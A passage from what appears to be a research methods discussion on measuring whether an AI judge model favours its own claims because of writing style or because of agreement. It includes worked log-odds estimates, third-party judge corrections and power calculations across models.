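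Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so comparing them is not an adequate check of meaning. Modarres and colleagues identified authors from embeddings alone 66.0% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 50.9% when they removed formatting, punctuation, capitals and the words at each end, although most of the content remained.

To check the style, the researcher can train a classifier to identify the intended style of each text, but such a check can be misleading. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, studied passages about financial risk by seven models. A classifier trained on the original passages identified the author of paraphrased ones only 51.0% of the time, which might suggest that the paraphrase had removed much of the style. But when the training data included rewritten passages, the same type of classifier was right 99.8% of the time. The traces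 were still there, and the original classifier had not learned to use them. (Armstrong chose paraphrasers from a different family than the author, so the classifier may also have learned to tell paraphrasers apart.)

The classifier should be trained on rewritten texts that answer questions outside the main experiment. It should distinguish the judge's style from the rival's, whichever claim a text makes. Among texts in a single style, it should not be able to tell whether a claim came from the judge or the rival. If it can, some features of the judge's writing, perhaps the number of reasons or the amount of detail, have carried over into the rewritten texts along with its claims.

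Perplexity provides another check, since a claim should have lower perplexity for the judge when it is written in the judge's own style than when it is written in the rival's. The calculation should include the passage and the question as context. Ardoin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries with human ones. When the model was given the article and instructions, a random summary of its own had lower perplexity than a random human one 99.2% of the time. Without that context, the figure was 47.9%, which is close to chance.

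### Estimating the weights of style and agreement

The judge compares the weather claim with the doctor claim in four conditions, seeing the two claims in both orders each time. In the matched condition, each claim is in the wording of the model that made it. In the crossed condition, each is in the other model's wording. In the third condition, both claims are in the judge's wording, and in the fourth, both are in the rival's.

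Suppose the judge picks its own claim 70% of the time in the matched condition and 60% in the crossed condition. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405. In the additive model these equal q + b + c and q − b + c, so:

b = (0.847 − 0.405) ÷ 2 = 0.221

q + c = (0.847 + 0.405) ÷ 2 = 0.626

If the two claims are equally well supported, q is zero and c is 0.626. Agreement would then have almost three times the weight of style.

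The two equal-wording conditions test whether the additive model is right. If it is, the log-odds should be 0.626 with no difference in style, and the judge should pick its own claim about 65% of the time. A clearly higher rate would suggest that the judge gives claims more weight when both answers have the same style, which could explain the judge-paraphrasing result.

For n independent pairs and a vote share of p, the standard error of the log-odds is 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 400 pairs per condition, this is 0.109 at 70% and 0.102 at 60%. Therefore:

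Standard error of b = ½ × √(0.109² + 0.102²) ≈ 0.075

The 95% interval for b runs from about 0.07 to 0.37, so wording affects the judge's vote, but the effect could be small or fairly large. Halving the interval's width would require 1,600 pairs per condition. The test of the additive model is also imprecise. With 400 pairs in each of the four conditions, it could clearly detect a difference only if the equal-wording votes were about five percentage points away from 65%.

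Even 400 pairs may be hard to find. A judge that gets a fifth of QuALITY's 2,086 validation questions wrong has only about 417 wrong answers, and each can be used only if the rival answered the same question correctly. Adding rivals produces more comparisons, but they aren't independent because they reuse the same wrong answers from the judge.

Using the same questions in every condition makes the estimate of b more precise, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out when the researcher subtracts one vote from the other. If votes in the matched and crossed conditions correlate at 0.5, the standard error of b falls to about 0.053. The standard error of q + c rises to about 0.091, because adding the votes doesn't cancel those differences.

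### Using third-party votes to correct for quality

In the main set the judge's claim is wrong, so q is probably negative. To estimate it, third-party judges compare the same pairs of texts. Suppose they pick the judge's claim 45% of the time in the matched condition and 41% in the crossed condition. Their log-odds are −0.201 and −0.364. The average, −0.282, is an estimate of q. Half the difference, 0.082, is how much the judge's wording helps a claim with other judges too. The corrected weights are:

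c = 0.626 + 0.282 ≈ 0.91

b = 0.221 − 0.082 ≈ 0.14

The correction gives agreement more weight and style less, but it also adds uncertainty. If the third-party votes are about as precise as the judge's own, the standard error of b rises to roughly 0.10, and the confidence interval for b includes zero. Using several third-party judges per pair would reduce this extra error.

Third-party judges' own answers to the question can also affect their choices. Suppose those who answered that the weather was to blame pick that claim 58% of the time, while those who correctly answered that the captain was waiting for the doctor pick it 29% of the time. The log-odds are 0.32 and −0.90, and their average, −0.29, is a reasonable estimate of q if agreement with their own answer affects both groups equally. If all the third-party judges had answered correctly, the researcher would have estimated q as −0.90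 and c as about 1.5, which is much too high. The experiment should therefore include both judges who made the same mistake and judges who didn't, and average the two groups' log-odds with equal weight.

Having both groups also helps separate agreement from authorship, as the substitutes with the same wrong answer do in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Half the difference between the groups' log-odds is 0.61, which is the weight these judges give to a claim they share but did not write. The judge's own c is 0.30 higher, at 0.91. The judge may recognise its answer by the content, agree with the particular reasons given, or simply give more weight to claims than the other judges do.

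### More models or more trials

These estimates describe one judge. More pairs would make them more precise, but wouldn't show whether other judges behave in the same way.

Żatuchin calculated how large a study would need to be to detect an own-model premium of five percentage points if every model judged text by every model. With five models and 200 trials for each combination of writer and judge, the chance of detecting it is 66%. With 3,000 trials per combination, it rises to 85%. Eight models with 200 trials do about as well, at 86%, and need 12,800 trials in total rather than 75,000. The reason is clear from the formula for the standard error:

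Standard error of the premium = √((v + p × (1 − p) ÷ n) ÷ (k − 1))

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of trials per combination, p is the typical vote share, and v is the variation between combinations that more trials don't reduce. Once n reaches a few hundred, v is the larger term, and only more models can reduce its effect.

This variation can be large. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-4's film summaries to human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. An analysis that treats each trial as independent ignores this variation and can make a result look far too certain. For the product, paper and film descriptions together, an analysis of individual trials put the own-model premium almost four standard errors above zero, but Żatuchin's test, which compares whole models, found no clear premium.

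The same applies to b. Suppose its true value varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each judge's estimate of it has a standard error of 0.075. With five judges, the average has a standard error of 0.096. Using four times as many pairs per judge reduces that error only to 0.091, while using ten judges reduces it to 0.068.

Żatuchin also recommends testing several models from each company, to distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for its family's. Researchers should record which answer came first in each trial to account for order effects.

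### What the results would mean

The table shows the votes that different explanations predict when q is about −0.28, as in the example. Each percentage is how often the judge, or a balanced group of third-party judges, picks the judge's wrong claim.

| Explanation | Judge: matched | Judge: equal wording | Judge: crossed | Third parties: matched | Third parties: crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
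| Style only (b = 0.5) | 55% | 43% | 31% | 43% | 43% |
| Agreement only | 65% | 65% | 65% | 43% | 43% |
| Style and agreement | 70% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Style and agreement, with claims weighing more when wording is equal | 70% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| Agreement, plus wording that every judge prefers | 70% | 65% | 60% | 48% | 38% |

If only style matters, the judge and third parties pick the judge's claim equally often once the wording is equal. If only agreement matters, the judge picks its claim more often than they do, and at the same rate in every condition. Third-party votes are needed to tell whether the judge prefers its own style or wording that every judge likes, because their votes also change between the matched and crossed conditions when the wording is generally more appealing.

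The two equal-wording conditions may also give different results. If the judge picks the weather claim 70% of the time when both texts are formal and 60% when both are plain, formal wording may make the weakness of that claim harder to detect. Third-party judges should then show a similar difference. If they don't, the judge may favour its own claim more strongly when the wording is familiar, and a single value of b would not describe its behaviour.

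An estimate of b near zero is informative only if the style check succeeded. If the outside writer reproduced only half of the difference between the two styles, the experiment would measure only half of b, and a judge with a moderate preference for its own style could appear to have almost none. A judge that picks each claim about half the time in every condition may be guessing. A competence test like the one Yang and colleagues used would detect this.

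On the questions the judge got right, q should be positive, but b and c should be similar to their values in the main set. If b is much larger when the judge is wrong, the judge may be relying on style mainly when its answer is uncertain. Rewording would then prevent some harmful votes without removing many legitimate ones. If b is the same in both sets, rewording would remove legitimate votes too.
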